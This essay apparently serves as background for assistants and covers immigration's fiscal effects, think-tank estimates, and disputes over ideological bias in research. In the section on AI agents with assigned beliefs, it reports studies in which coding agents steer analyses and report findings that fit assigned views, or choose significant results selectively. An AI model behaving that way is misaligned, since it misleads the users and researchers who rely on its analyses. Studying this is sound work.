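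If an estimate charges everyone the average cost of public spending in a country that runs deficits, the average resident, native or immigrant, costs more than they pay. Leaving out defense and interest can reverse that result. Bier and colleagues find that, without those items, the average US resident paid more than they received in 26 of the 30 years studied. So a claim that immigrants "cost more than they pay", or the reverse, may reflect the accounting method more than anything about immigrants. To interpret it, readers need the figure for natives, calculated the same way.

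The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016) estimated both annual and 75-year effects, counting immigrants' dependent children with their parents. NumbersUSA (2024), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, reports that all eight of the study's annual scenarios show a cost, ranging from $43 billion to $299 billion. Of the 75-year projections, some show a gain and others a cost, so an advocate could cite the same study for a cost of $299 billion a year or for a long-run gain. By NumbersUSA's account, the long-run projections show a gain only under the assumption that immigrants add nothing to spending on items such as defense and interest on the national debt. N-IUSSP, an online magazine on population research, also identifies the treatment of defense as a main driver of the Academies' results.

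Cato's estimate of a $14.5 trillion net gain from immigrants also depends on whether they are charged for spending such as defense and interest on old debt. Bier and colleagues count $24.2 trillion in taxes from immigrants and $13.6 trillion in spending on them, a surplus of $10.6 trillion. They then add $3.9 trillion in interest that governments saved by borrowing less. They assign immigrants no share of defense or interest on old debt. Those items and a few others, such as space flight, made up 29% of all government spending over the period, or about $60 trillion. Charging immigrants an equal share per person would add roughly $7 trillion to spending on them. The surplus before interest savings would fall to about $3.5 trillion, and the interest savings would also shrink.

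Bier and colleagues charge immigrants nothing for defense, arguing that the military would be the same size if the country had a million more or fewer people. This is convincing for a million people, but their totals imply an average of more than 35 million immigrants. It is harder to be confident that the country would have had the same military for thirty years with 35 million fewer people. City Journal's *No, More Immigration Won’t Fix the Federal Budget*, a reply to Cato from the Manhattan Institute's magazine, argues that even defense spending rises with population. That may be true, but the Manhattan Institute's latest model also leaves defense out.

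### The children

A child born in the United States to immigrant parents is an American citizen. Bier and colleagues therefore attribute spending on the child's schooling and benefits to the US-born, while CIS attributes it to the parents. Steven Camarota, CIS's research director, defends this choice in *CIS vs. Cato on Immigrant Welfare* (2026), arguing that governments would not have spent the money if the parents were not in the country.

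He is right about that if the question is how immigration affects the budget. But without immigration, governments would not have collected the children's later taxes either, and an account that covers one year of a child's schooling includes the cost but not those taxes. N-IUSSP calls the fiscal performance of immigrants' children, as the National Academies measured it, "stellar".

Camarota estimates that educating the US-born children of immigrants costs roughly $200 billion, evidently per year. Cato's surplus for 2023 was $572 billion before interest savings, so subtracting this cost would still leave more than $350 billion. Bier and colleagues likewise report that immigrants and their children together had a positive effect in every year. But when immigrants are charged equally for defense and interest, the surplus over thirty years is $3.5 trillion, or less than $120 billion a year.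 Schooling was presumably cheaper in the 1990s than it is now, so charging for schooling as well would bring the thirty-year total somewhere near zero, before counting the taxes paid by children who have grown up.

The same choice explains much of a separate disagreement about welfare. *Welfare Use by Immigrants and the U.S.-Born, 2024*, a Center for Immigration Studies (CIS) report by Camarota and Zeigler (2026), finds that 53% of immigrant-headed households use at least one welfare program, compared with 37% of native-headed households. According to Brookings, Cato found that immigrants used 21% less in benefits per person than natives in 2022. Both findings can be accurate because they measure different things. CIS counts households that receive any benefit, including those that receive it only for a US-born child. Cato measures dollars per person and attributes a US-born child's benefits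 to natives. Cato also includes Social Security and Medicare, which go mostly to older people, while CIS leaves them out.

### One year or a lifetime

People cost governments money as children, usually pay in while they work, and cost money again when they retire. A single-year estimate counts each immigrant at only one point in this cycle. Most immigrants arrive as young adults, after another country has paid for their schooling, so a single-year estimate for a recently arrived population tends to look favorable.

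A lifetime estimate adds up money from different decades, and economists usually do this with *net present value*. They divide an amount due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. At a discount rate of 3%, $10,000 of tax in thirty years is worth about $4,100 now.

The choice of discount rate can turn an estimated gain into a loss. Suppose that a child's schooling costs $13,000 a year in years 1 to 13, and that from year 18 this person pays $6,000 a year more in taxes than they use in public services, for 40 years. Without discounting, the government gains $71,000. At 1% it gains about $9,000, and at 3% it loses about $54,000. The right rate depends on what governments pay to borrow and on how much weight today's taxpayers should give to later ones, so it can't be determined by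 surveying immigrants.

The length of the period studied matters just as much. In 1997, the National Academies projected that the average immigrant would cost $3,000 over a lifetime but that the immigrant's descendants would add $83,000 over the next 300 years. The Center for Immigration Studies' *The Impact of New Americans*, which discusses this projection, explains that the family's yearly balance turns positive after 22 years and that the family needs another 18 to pay back what it has cost. A study covering 30 years would therefore report a loss, while one covering 50 would report a gain. Most of the projected benefit comes from the descendants, so it depends on a forecast of American taxes up to 300 years ahead, which few people would trust much.

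Cato's estimate uses thirty years of historical data, which avoids forecasting but, like a snapshot, leaves out future costs. City Journal points out that the average immigrant is now 46, so much of the spending on their pensions and health care is still to come. Bier and colleagues anticipate this objection by noting that immigrants who arrived between 1990 and 1993 were still paying in more than they received in 2022 and 2023. This is useful evidence, although someone who arrived at 25 in 1992 was only 56 in 2023, still below retirement age.

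Interest also builds up over a long period. Cato's headline estimate of the saving in 2023 was $878 billion. About $306 billion of that was interest on debt that governments had avoided in earlier years. Any error in the estimates of early surpluses therefore grows with time.

### Federal budgets and local ones

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan estimates to Congress, has estimated how the surge in immigration that began in 2021 affects the federal budget. *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy* (2024) compares CBO's forecast with a scenario in which 8.7 million fewer people came between 2021 and 2026. In CBO's estimate, the surge adds $1.2 trillion to federal revenue and $0.3 trillion to spending from 2024 to 2034, which cuts deficits by $0.9 trillion.

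That figure leaves out *discretionary spending*, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The Congressional Budget Office calculates that this spending would rise by $0.2 trillion if lawmakers kept funding for the relevant programs in line with population, which would reduce the gain to about $0.7 trillion. The estimate also stops in 2034, long before most of these immigrants retire.

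States and localities did worse. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of the Surge in Immigration on State and Local Budgets*, published in June 2025, covers only 2023. That year the surge brought in $10.1 billion, mainly through sales taxes, and added $19.3 billion in spending, with the largest increases in schooling, shelter and border security. The net cost was $9.2 billion, or $9.8 billion on a wider measure that includes costs such as crowded classrooms. Southwest Ledger's *Immigration surge cost state, local governments $9B in 2023, nonpartisan CBO says* puts the number of additional residents at 4.4 million, which makes the cost about $2,100 each. The net cost equaled 0.3% of state and local spending, though cities that ran large shelters bore far more than their share.

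So an answer that is accurate for the federal budget can be wrong for New York City's. Cato is unusual in finding a large gain at both levels, $7.9 trillion federal and $6.6 trillion state and local, including interest savings. The CBO says that research has generally found the opposite for states and localities. Much of the difference arises because Cato doesn't count the schooling of immigrants' US-born children as a cost of the immigrants themselves, and states and localities pay for most of that schooling. The two estimates also cover different people, since the CBO studied new arrivals, some of whom needed shelter, while Cato studied everyone born abroad, including doctors who came in 1980.

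Writing for CIS in *CBO's Estimated Cost of the Border Surge Is Not Meaningful*, Richwine (2024) argues that the CBO should have refused to give a federal figure because it knew so little about the people concerned. The CBO calls its estimates "very uncertain". Richwine's objection would apply at least as strongly to a lifetime estimate for illegal immigrants, such as the $68,000 from CIS.

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) has since estimated the effect of a change in the other direction. It projected in early 2026 that the administration's actions on immigration would add $0.5 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2035. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a left-leaning think tank, attributes this mainly to fewer people paying taxes.

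### Taxes that other people pay

Immigrants can also change how much tax everyone else pays. Of the $0.9 trillion in the CBO's federal estimate, $611 billion comes directly from the immigrants' own taxes and benefits, and $285 billion comes from changes in the wider economy. The CBO expects those changes to include higher interest rates, which make the national debt more expensive, whereas Bier and colleagues suggest that immigrants lower interest rates by reducing the debt.

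Low-skilled immigrants also affect public budgets indirectly, through natives' wages. If they raise high-skilled natives' pay and lower low-skilled natives' pay, as in the standard wage model, the first group pays more tax and the second pays less. In a progressive tax system, these changes don't cancel out. Suppose high-skilled natives gain $100 and pay 35% of it in tax, while low-skilled natives lose $100 on which they would have paid 20%. Natives' total income hasn't changed, but the government collects $15 more. Mark Colas and Dominik Sachs, in *The Indirect Fiscal Benefits of Low-Skilled Immigration* (2024), estimate that this effect gains the government roughly $750 a year per average low-skilled immigrant in the United States. That is enough to turn a small loss into a surplus, but not to offset the $5,000 deficit of the household above. The gain also depends on how wages respond to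 immigration, which labor economists still dispute.

Another effect works through capital. A firm that hires an immigrant also needs equipment, such as a desk, a truck or a machine, and pays tax on the profit from it. Michael Clemens, the economist who also challenged Borjas over Miami, argued in 2021 that the usual accounts are biased because they omit this tax. When he included it, he found that even the average recent immigrant without a high-school diploma leaves other taxpayers at least $128,000 better off over the long run. The Cato Institute adopted his correction in an earlier forecasting model.

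The correction makes sense if the equipment would not otherwise exist in the country. If investors would have put the same money into another American business, the government would have taxed the profit anyway, and the immigrant should get less credit for it. Which case applies depends on how quickly and fully capital adjusts, and many of the wage estimates also differ on this question.

Bier and colleagues call their $14.5 trillion estimate a lower bound because it leaves out immigrants' effect on economic growth, but it is a lower bound only if one accepts the rest of their accounting. They also include at least one indirect effect, the extra property tax that governments collect when immigration raises house prices, which makes up about 4% of the taxes they attribute to immigrants. City Journal objects that they count this revenue but leave out the cost of the schools that property taxes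 fund.

### Three think tanks

The latest estimates from three American think tanks differ sharply because the think tanks count different things. Each think tank also has a view on policy. Fortune (2026) describes Cato as libertarian, and its researchers generally want more legal immigration. The Manhattan Institute is conservative and wants fewer low-skilled and more high-skilled immigrants. CIS wants less immigration overall, stricter enforcement and selection by skill.

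The Manhattan figures come from Di Martino's (2025) *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration (2025 Update)*. He counts only the federal budget, includes children and grandchildren, leaves out defense, and adds up dollars over 10 or 30 years without discounting or adjusting for inflation.

| Body and author | Result | Choice that does most to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute, Bier and colleagues | All immigrants, all levels of government, 1994–2023: +$14.5 trillion | No charge for defense or old debt interest, and US-born children counted as natives |
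| Manhattan Institute, Di Martino | Federal budget over 30 years: +$350,000 for an average new legal immigrant, −$80,000 for an average new unlawful one | Descendants included, in a period too short for most of them to pay much tax |
| Center for Immigration Studies, Camarota | Lifetime of an illegal immigrant: −$68,000 | National Academies estimates by age and education, applied to a group with little schooling |

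The rows cover different people, periods and governments, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. CIS's figure for illegal immigrants does not contradict the gain Manhattan finds for legal ones, and the two think tanks roughly agree about illegal immigrants. Cato disagrees with both about illegal immigrants. It finds a gain of $6.3 trillion from noncitizens, about half of whom were in the country illegally.

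Some of the disagreement is about facts. City Journal compares Cato's figure for 2013, a gain of $10,349 from the average immigrant, with census data. Counting children and others who did not work, immigrants that year had an average income of under $25,000, paid about $5,400 each in federal income and payroll taxes, and received $3,500 in direct federal benefits, which leaves $1,900. The gap is a fair reason to be suspicious of Cato's figure, but the $1,900 covers only federal taxes and benefits, while about 40% of the taxes in Cato's account go to states and localities. Cato's February paper says that immigrants paid 23% more tax per head than natives over the thirty years, but a later Cato post says about 17%.

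EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2026) concludes that immigration does not, on net, increase the national debt, citing Cato and the CBO. That is a reasonable summary for the federal budget over the periods Cato and the CBO studied, but too firm for all levels of government combined, where the National Academies' annual scenarios suggest the opposite.

### Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain

American results do not transfer well to Europe, and Di Martino warns against using his there. European welfare states spend more on working-age adults, and they have taken in a larger proportion of refugees. Some, such as Denmark and the Netherlands, also have better data. Their population registers link each resident's taxes, benefits and family, so researchers can rely less on what people recall in surveys.

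Denmark's Ministry of Finance calculated that immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants cost the public finances a net 31 billion kroner in 2018, while those from Western countries contributed a net 7 billion. *Borderless Welfare State* (2023), by Jan van de Beek and colleagues, used Dutch registers to estimate balances over a whole lifetime. It found that people who came to work contributed on average, while those who came for asylum cost a great deal. Neither result shows that origin or visa causes the difference, since these groups also differ in education, age and right to work.

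Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, took another approach in 2024 and modeled illustrative migrants who arrive at 25. A migrant with average earnings contributes more over a working life than a British-born worker on the same pay, because Britain did not pay for the migrant's childhood. A migrant who earns half the average is a net cost. These results depend largely on the earnings the forecaster chose to assume.

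### Education and age at arrival

Immigrants with more education have a better fiscal balance under nearly every method. Cato attributes $11.7 trillion of the $14.5 trillion to college graduates. Di Martino estimates that admitting a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree gains the federal government $1.6 million over 30 years, including the effect of descendants, and that admitting one with an advanced degree gains it $3.1 million. Camarota attributes the cost of illegal immigrants to low education and the resulting low pay. In separate testimony, *The Cost of Illegal Immigration to Taxpayers* (2024), he says that laziness and fraud are not the reason, and that illegal immigrants work at high rates. Clemens's correction narrows the gap between education levels but does not remove it.

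Age at arrival matters nearly as much, and its effect depends on how many years the estimate covers. Di Martino estimates that, among immigrants with some college education but no bachelor's degree, one who arrives at 50 brings the federal government a net gain of $90,000 over 10 years, while one who arrives at 10 costs it $59,000. Over 30 years, the one who arrived at 50 costs $600,000, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, while the one who arrived at 10 roughly breaks even and still has decades of work ahead. In his 2024 lifetime estimates, immigrants who arrive after 55 are a net cost at every level of education.

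Estimates disagree most about young immigrants with little schooling. Di Martino says in his summary that immigrants without college degrees receive more than they pay, even before retirement, but his detailed results vary. A 30-year-old immigrant with some college but no bachelor's degree improves the federal budget by more than $500,000 over 30 years. One without a high-school diploma improves it by $35,000 when Di Martino counts only the immigrant, but worsens it by more than $130,000 when he includes descendants. Cato's earlier model gives a similar immigrant, arriving at 25 and without descendants, a lifetime value of +$216,000 in present value.

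## Do researchers' own politics explain the disagreement?

The three think tanks each publish budget estimates that suit the immigration policy they want. Published studies alone can't show whether academic researchers' results also suit their politics, because researchers with different politics may also have used different data or asked different questions. A better test is to record researchers' views first, then give them all the same data and question. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke published such a test in 2022, though their question was about public opinion rather than wages or budgets.

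### One dataset, 71 teams

This experiment was a *many-analyst study*, in which many teams analyze the same data to answer the same question. Here the question was whether immigration reduces public support for social programs, as it might if voters resent paying for newcomers. According to Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), the organizers first asked 158 researchers, who worked in 71 teams, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team then reproduced a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no effect in 17 countries, and extended it as the team thought best. The data came from an international survey about whether governments should provide things like jobs, health care and housing.

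The teams estimated 1,253 models. The organizers converted every result to the same unit, the change in the probability that someone supports a program when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The 10th percentile was −0.071, a fall of 7 percentage points in support, and the 90th was 0.052, a rise of 5. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) drew 20 of the teams at random and found that 58.5% of their models had a confidence interval that included zero, 22.1% were significantly negative and 19.4% were significantly positive. Sampling error can't explain much of the variation between results, because every team started from the same survey responses.

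Part of the spread comes from teams estimating different quantities, as in the wage literature. One team might measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad and another as net arrivals each year, and the two need not affect public opinion equally. So the experiment can suggest how politics might enter immigration research, but it can't show how much of the gap between wage studies is political.

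### The reanalysis

The 2022 paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Borjas, the economist who found large wage losses in Miami, then reanalyzed the data with Breznau, one of the original organizers. They concluded that ideology did matter.

Their objection to the earlier test is good. That test compared teams with different views while holding their methods constant. If researchers' views affect their results by influencing which methods they choose, holding methods constant removes the effect the test is meant to detect.

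Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. The average result was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. These differences are small, but the gap grows when Borjas and Breznau adjust for the researchers' disciplines, which they do because academic training may shape both politics and methods. The table combines figures from the article and from *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau 2026).

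| How they calculated the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference between the averages | 0.033 | – |
| Each team counted equally, no adjustments | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for disciplines, skills, experience and team size (preferred) | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| The same, using only the lead author's discipline | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| The same, with a category for every combination of disciplines | 0.080 | 0.032 |

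The 95% confidence interval for the preferred estimate runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so even if the analysis is right, the effect could be modest or very large.

Borjas and Breznau trace about two-thirds of the 0.085 gap to five choices: whether to combine the survey questions into one index, measure immigration as a stock or a flow, use a model that allows for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year, include every country, and include the 2016 survey. They calculated the average result for each combination of these choices. The combinations that anti-immigration teams picked averaged 0.058 lower than those that pro-immigration teams picked, which is 68% of the gap. With another measure of ideology, the share is 54%.

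This calculation is partly circular. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so the "expected" result for those combinations is what those teams found.

Even taken at face value, the link with ideology would explain little of the overall disagreement. Borjas and Breznau's preferred model, which includes ideology and all the adjustments, accounts for about 7% of the variation among the 1,253 results. Some of the remaining variation is within teams, which no characteristic of a team could explain, but a great deal of the rest has no known connection with politics.

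### Four missing teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argue that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. Four teams were each the only one in their discipline category. Because the model gave each category its own average, these teams had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Their 80 results went against the ideology hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The Miami regression that gave every group its own average had a similar flaw.

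They also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the results differently than in an earlier paper that one of the two wrote with the same data. With the earlier paper's choices, the effect is again indistinguishable from zero.

The newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes a further argument from Auspurg and Brüderl's comment. The link with ideology is weak in the raw data and becomes significant only after the adjustment for disciplines, a pattern statisticians call *suppression*. Suppression is rare and often a sign of a badly specified model, so researchers should have a reason to expect it. Auspurg and Brüderl find no such reason in the paper. They ran 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

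Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and secondary data, that the comment contains no new evidence that would require a correction, and that the accusation of a coding error is false. In a version of the reply dated June 23, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl's checks may be biased, because the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust.

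The term "coding error" seems too strong, since Borjas and Breznau described their coding openly and tried two alternatives. The version that uses only the lead author's discipline has just six categories, so few teams, if any, should have been alone in one, and the gap was still 0.068. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is not obviously zero either, although the link rounds to zero when they measure ideology by the team's average score. But their reply about the critics' record doesn't restore the four teams. People who recheck studies may well pick the ones they already doubt, and would then find many failures without being biased.

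Both sides also cite large numbers of models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance, while Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 96% of theirs. Each side decided which choices to vary, so comparing these percentages doesn't show which side is right. There were only nine anti-immigration teams, so the result can change depending on how researchers treat a few of them.

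Neither side disputes the huge spread of results, and the argument that the 2022 test could not have detected an effect of ideology on methods still stands. The claim that ideology shifted the results is plausible but weakly supported, so an assistant should not present it as established. It also should not say the dispute has shown that researchers are unbiased, because a test with so few restrictionists could easily miss a real effect.

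A more basic problem with using this experiment to look for political bias is that it isn't clear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. A reader commenting on the newsletter post points out that some libertarians favor immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programs. The researchers' views on policy were almost unrelated to what they expected to find (a correlation of −0.08), and their expectations did not significantly predict their results. On wages, it is much clearer which finding helps which side, so political bias could be stronger in wage research than in this experiment, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

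### AI agents with assigned beliefs

An experimenter can't randomly assign political beliefs to human researchers but can easily assign them to AI agents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the same survey data to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run their own analysis code. They told some agents that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and others that they wanted much more relaxed ones. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and didn't tell any to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

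The agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results. The average gap between them was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents saw their earlier results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose a main finding. In one case, two agents got nearly identical small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries and added controls.

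Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removes any real relationship on average. The two groups still differed by 0.008, less than half the original gap. Since there was no real relationship to find, the agents' choices must have produced this difference.

Someone who read only the final reports would have had trouble noticing this. A different AI model checked 160 reports for major errors, covering this question and three others on coffee, social media and gut bacteria, and passed 137 of them (86%). Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40 of the reports. At least two of the three passed 78% of those, though they often disagreed with one another.

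The 72% figure is less impressive than it looks. Miao and colleagues counted a human team as anti-immigration if it firmly believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, whatever immigration policy it wanted. That belief was almost unrelated to the researchers' policy preferences, so the 0.028 difference is not really a gap between political camps.

The finding about the agents doesn't depend on this comparison, or on who is right about the four missing teams. Miao and colleagues assigned each agent a belief and kept the data, the model and the task the same, so the beliefs must have caused the difference.

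It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary use. The agents with assigned beliefs were also told to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and every round began with a reminder to "recall your perspective". Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found instead that an assigned anti-immigration view changed the agents' methods but not their estimates or conclusions. When they explicitly asked the agents for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

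Coding agents can also favor a result simply because it is statistically significant. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran agents on subsamples of the same data and checked whether they chose an analysis more often when its result looked favorable. With data on immigration and welfare support, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. When asked for one compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, whereas a sound test should produce one about 5% of the time.

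### The m-value

Every standard error and confidence interval in the wage literature takes the researcher's analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose a number, the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), that shows how unusual a result is among all the analyses that a competent researcher could have run on the same data. The more familiar *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one reported if the true effect were zero and researchers repeated the same analysis on new samples. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis instead:

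*m* = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)

Here *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 defensible analyses give a result at or below the reported one. Then *m* is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. The doubling allows for results that are unusual in either direction.

To get a large set of defensible analyses, Miao and colleagues used agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, and discarded analyses that failed the review. This left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of these analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range is about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so for this question one study's confidence interval shows only about a third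 of the uncertainty.

If the human teams' results were typical of this set, about 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. The human experts may instead have thought of sensible analyses that the agents missed, since about a fifth of the human results came from types of model that the agents never used.

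An m-value also depends on who or what supplies the comparison set. The best analysis of a dataset may be unusual and so get a low m-value. If most analysts make the same mistake, a wrong answer will look typical.

Still, an assistant can use the idea without calculating anything. In Borjas's own checks on the Miami data, 16 estimates of the fall in dropouts' wages ranged from 4% to 30%, depending on the survey, the sample and the comparison cities. A user who hears only "30%" won't know that it is the most extreme estimate. Saying where a figure falls in the range is more useful than speculating about its author's politics.

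An assistant that tells users economists disagree about wages because of their politics is making an unproven claim. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies estimate and whom they count. The assistant can fairly say that researchers' choices matter, that their politics might influence those choices, and that the best-known evidence for this influence is disputed.

### Discounting an author

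Some economists think readers should trust Borjas less. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that critics keep finding errors in Borjas's work and that the errors always make immigration look worse.

Smith's main recent example is a February 2026 working paper in which Borjas found that workers on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners, earn less than comparable natives. In a passage Smith quotes, Jianxin He and Adam Ozimek object that Borjas compared visa applications from 2020 to 2023 with natives' pay in 2023 alone. Pay rose over those years, so the mismatch makes the visa holders look worse paid than they were. Correcting it cuts the gap roughly in half.

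They also object that Borjas adjusted for local wages using the area where visa holders work but the area where natives live. A native-born programmer may work at Google in Mountain View and live somewhere cheaper, such as Fremont. Compared with other people in Fremont, the programmer looks exceptionally well paid, which again exaggerates the gap.

Both objections are specific and easy to understand, so an assistant that cites the original estimate should mention them. They are a reason to distrust the size of Borjas's figure, but they don't by themselves show that visa holders earn as much as natives, because correcting the dates still leaves about half the gap.

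The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Smith's piece, makes the general case for discounting by arguing that honest mistakes should not all lean the same way. This argument has some merit for a new paper that nobody has checked. If corrections have shrunk an author's past estimates, it is reasonable to expect the next estimate to shrink too.

Critics don't choose papers to check at random. Suppose two economists have each written 20 papers, each with serious errors in six. If critics recheck all of the first economist's papers but only two of the second's, they will find six flawed papers by the first and, on average, fewer than one by the second. Critics are also more likely to recheck a surprising result, so an error that pushes an estimate toward the consensus can go unnoticed. To know whether Borjas makes more mistakes than other economists, someone would have to check their work as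 thoroughly as his.

Smith goes further and writes that Borjas "simply wants to conclude that immigration is bad", but mismatched years are not evidence of a motive. Smith also counts the four missing teams as a proven error, although Borjas and Breznau dispute this. Borjas's results do not always come out worse for immigration, since one of his wage estimates was slightly closer to zero than Card's.

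Reputation matters less once someone has found a specific error, because an assistant can then report the corrected figure. Any skepticism it applies to unchecked work should apply equally to everyone, including Di Martino, who has also had to correct mistakes. If a one-sided record justifies dismissing Borjas, it also justifies dismissing Auspurg and Brüderl, whose reanalyses have all had the same outcome.

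### A field with few restrictionists

The opposite worry is that researchers who study immigration mostly share one view, and so may overlook the same things. In the many-analyst experiment, nearly half of the researchers strongly favored relaxing immigration laws. Only 7.7% leaned clearly toward tougher laws, and nobody chose the toughest option. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some respondents hid their support for tougher laws because the organizers would see their answers. The researchers were volunteers, and more than four-fifths were sociologists or political scientists, so labor economists' views may be less one-sided.

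A shared bias is worse than one researcher's bias because averaging doesn't remove it. Independent random errors in 88 studies largely cancel out when the results are averaged. But if all 88 understate wage losses by the same amount, so does their average, and their agreement makes the wrong figure look more reliable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that academics judge research partly by its conclusions. Borjas and Breznau describe a study in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists that were identical except for the result. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when it found that the activists had better well-being. In a similar experiment in Norway, researchers rated the design of a made-up study on majority-minority relations more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. If reviewers of wage studies do the same, findings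 that immigration lowers wages will be harder to publish. One result from the meta-analysis of 2,992 wage estimates points the other way, since leading journals published negative estimates more often than other outlets did.

In the many-analyst experiment, other participants anonymously reviewed each team's methods without seeing its results. Although most of the researchers leaned toward relaxing immigration laws, the pro-immigration teams got the lowest average marks and the moderate teams got the highest. This is some evidence that the reviewers didn't favor their own side when judging methods, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to unwelcome results.

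Borjas and Breznau's own estimates also give a rough idea of how much the imbalance might matter. In their preferred model, pro-immigration teams' results were 0.027 higher than moderates' and anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. If the experiment had kept its 31 moderate teams but had 20 teams on each side, instead of 31 pro-immigration and nine anti-immigration, the average result would have been about 0.013 lower. That difference is roughly a tenth of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and it is an overestimate if Auspurg and Brüderl are right. But this calculation can't detect a bias that the moderates share. It also can't detect one that affects which questions researchers ask, because the organizers set the question for everyone.

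An assistant therefore has a reason to be somewhat less certain about a consensus in a lopsided field, but no basis for moving its estimate in either direction, including toward the views of the few restrictionists. Heterodox Academy, which promotes diversity of opinion in universities, favors adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. For Miami, economists from both sides would agree on who counts as a low-skilled native before any of them looked at the wages.

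## When does giving both sides mislead, and when does picking one?

An assistant has to answer questions about wages before economists settle the Miami dispute. If a user asks whether immigration lowers American workers' pay, the assistant could mislead them in two opposite ways. It could say that economists are split, with some finding that immigration sharply reduces workers' wages and others finding that it doesn't, or it could say that research has proved that no worker loses.

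Saying that economists are split creates false balance. They do disagree, but hardly any in the wage literature claim a large loss for workers in general. Borjas finds large losses only among high-school dropouts, and the standard model limits how far the average wage can fall. But a reply that no worker loses gives false certainty, because the British data show a loss near the bottom of the pay scale and the German records show slightly lower pay for natives who kept their jobs.

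One can check an answer for either mistake by comparing, claim by claim, the weight it gives each position with the weight of the evidence. The claim that immigration lowers dropouts' wages deserves a proper hearing from both sides, so an assistant can fairly quote Borjas and Card side by side. Doing the same for the average native's wage would mislead, because the claim that immigration greatly lowers it deserves little space.

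Both kinds of overconfidence appear in print. Stockton University's *Evolving Perceptions of Immigration*, a report on polling in New Jersey, describes a consensus among economists that immigration has no impact on native workers or, in many cases, a positive one. That is close to what many economists believe about the average native worker, but it omits the dispute about the least educated. Antoni and DeVore (2025) state the opposite just as firmly in their title, *Trump's Immigration Reset Is Lifting Wages and Forcing Real Economic Reform*. They published it in August, about six months into the new administration. Wages rise for many reasons, and economists usually need years of data and a comparison group to separate their effects.

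### Balance in the newspapers

Much of the research on false balance concerns climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) randomly sampled 636 news stories on global warming from four leading American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that addressed whether human activity contributed to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% gave both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% mentioned only the human contribution, and about 6% stressed doubts about it.

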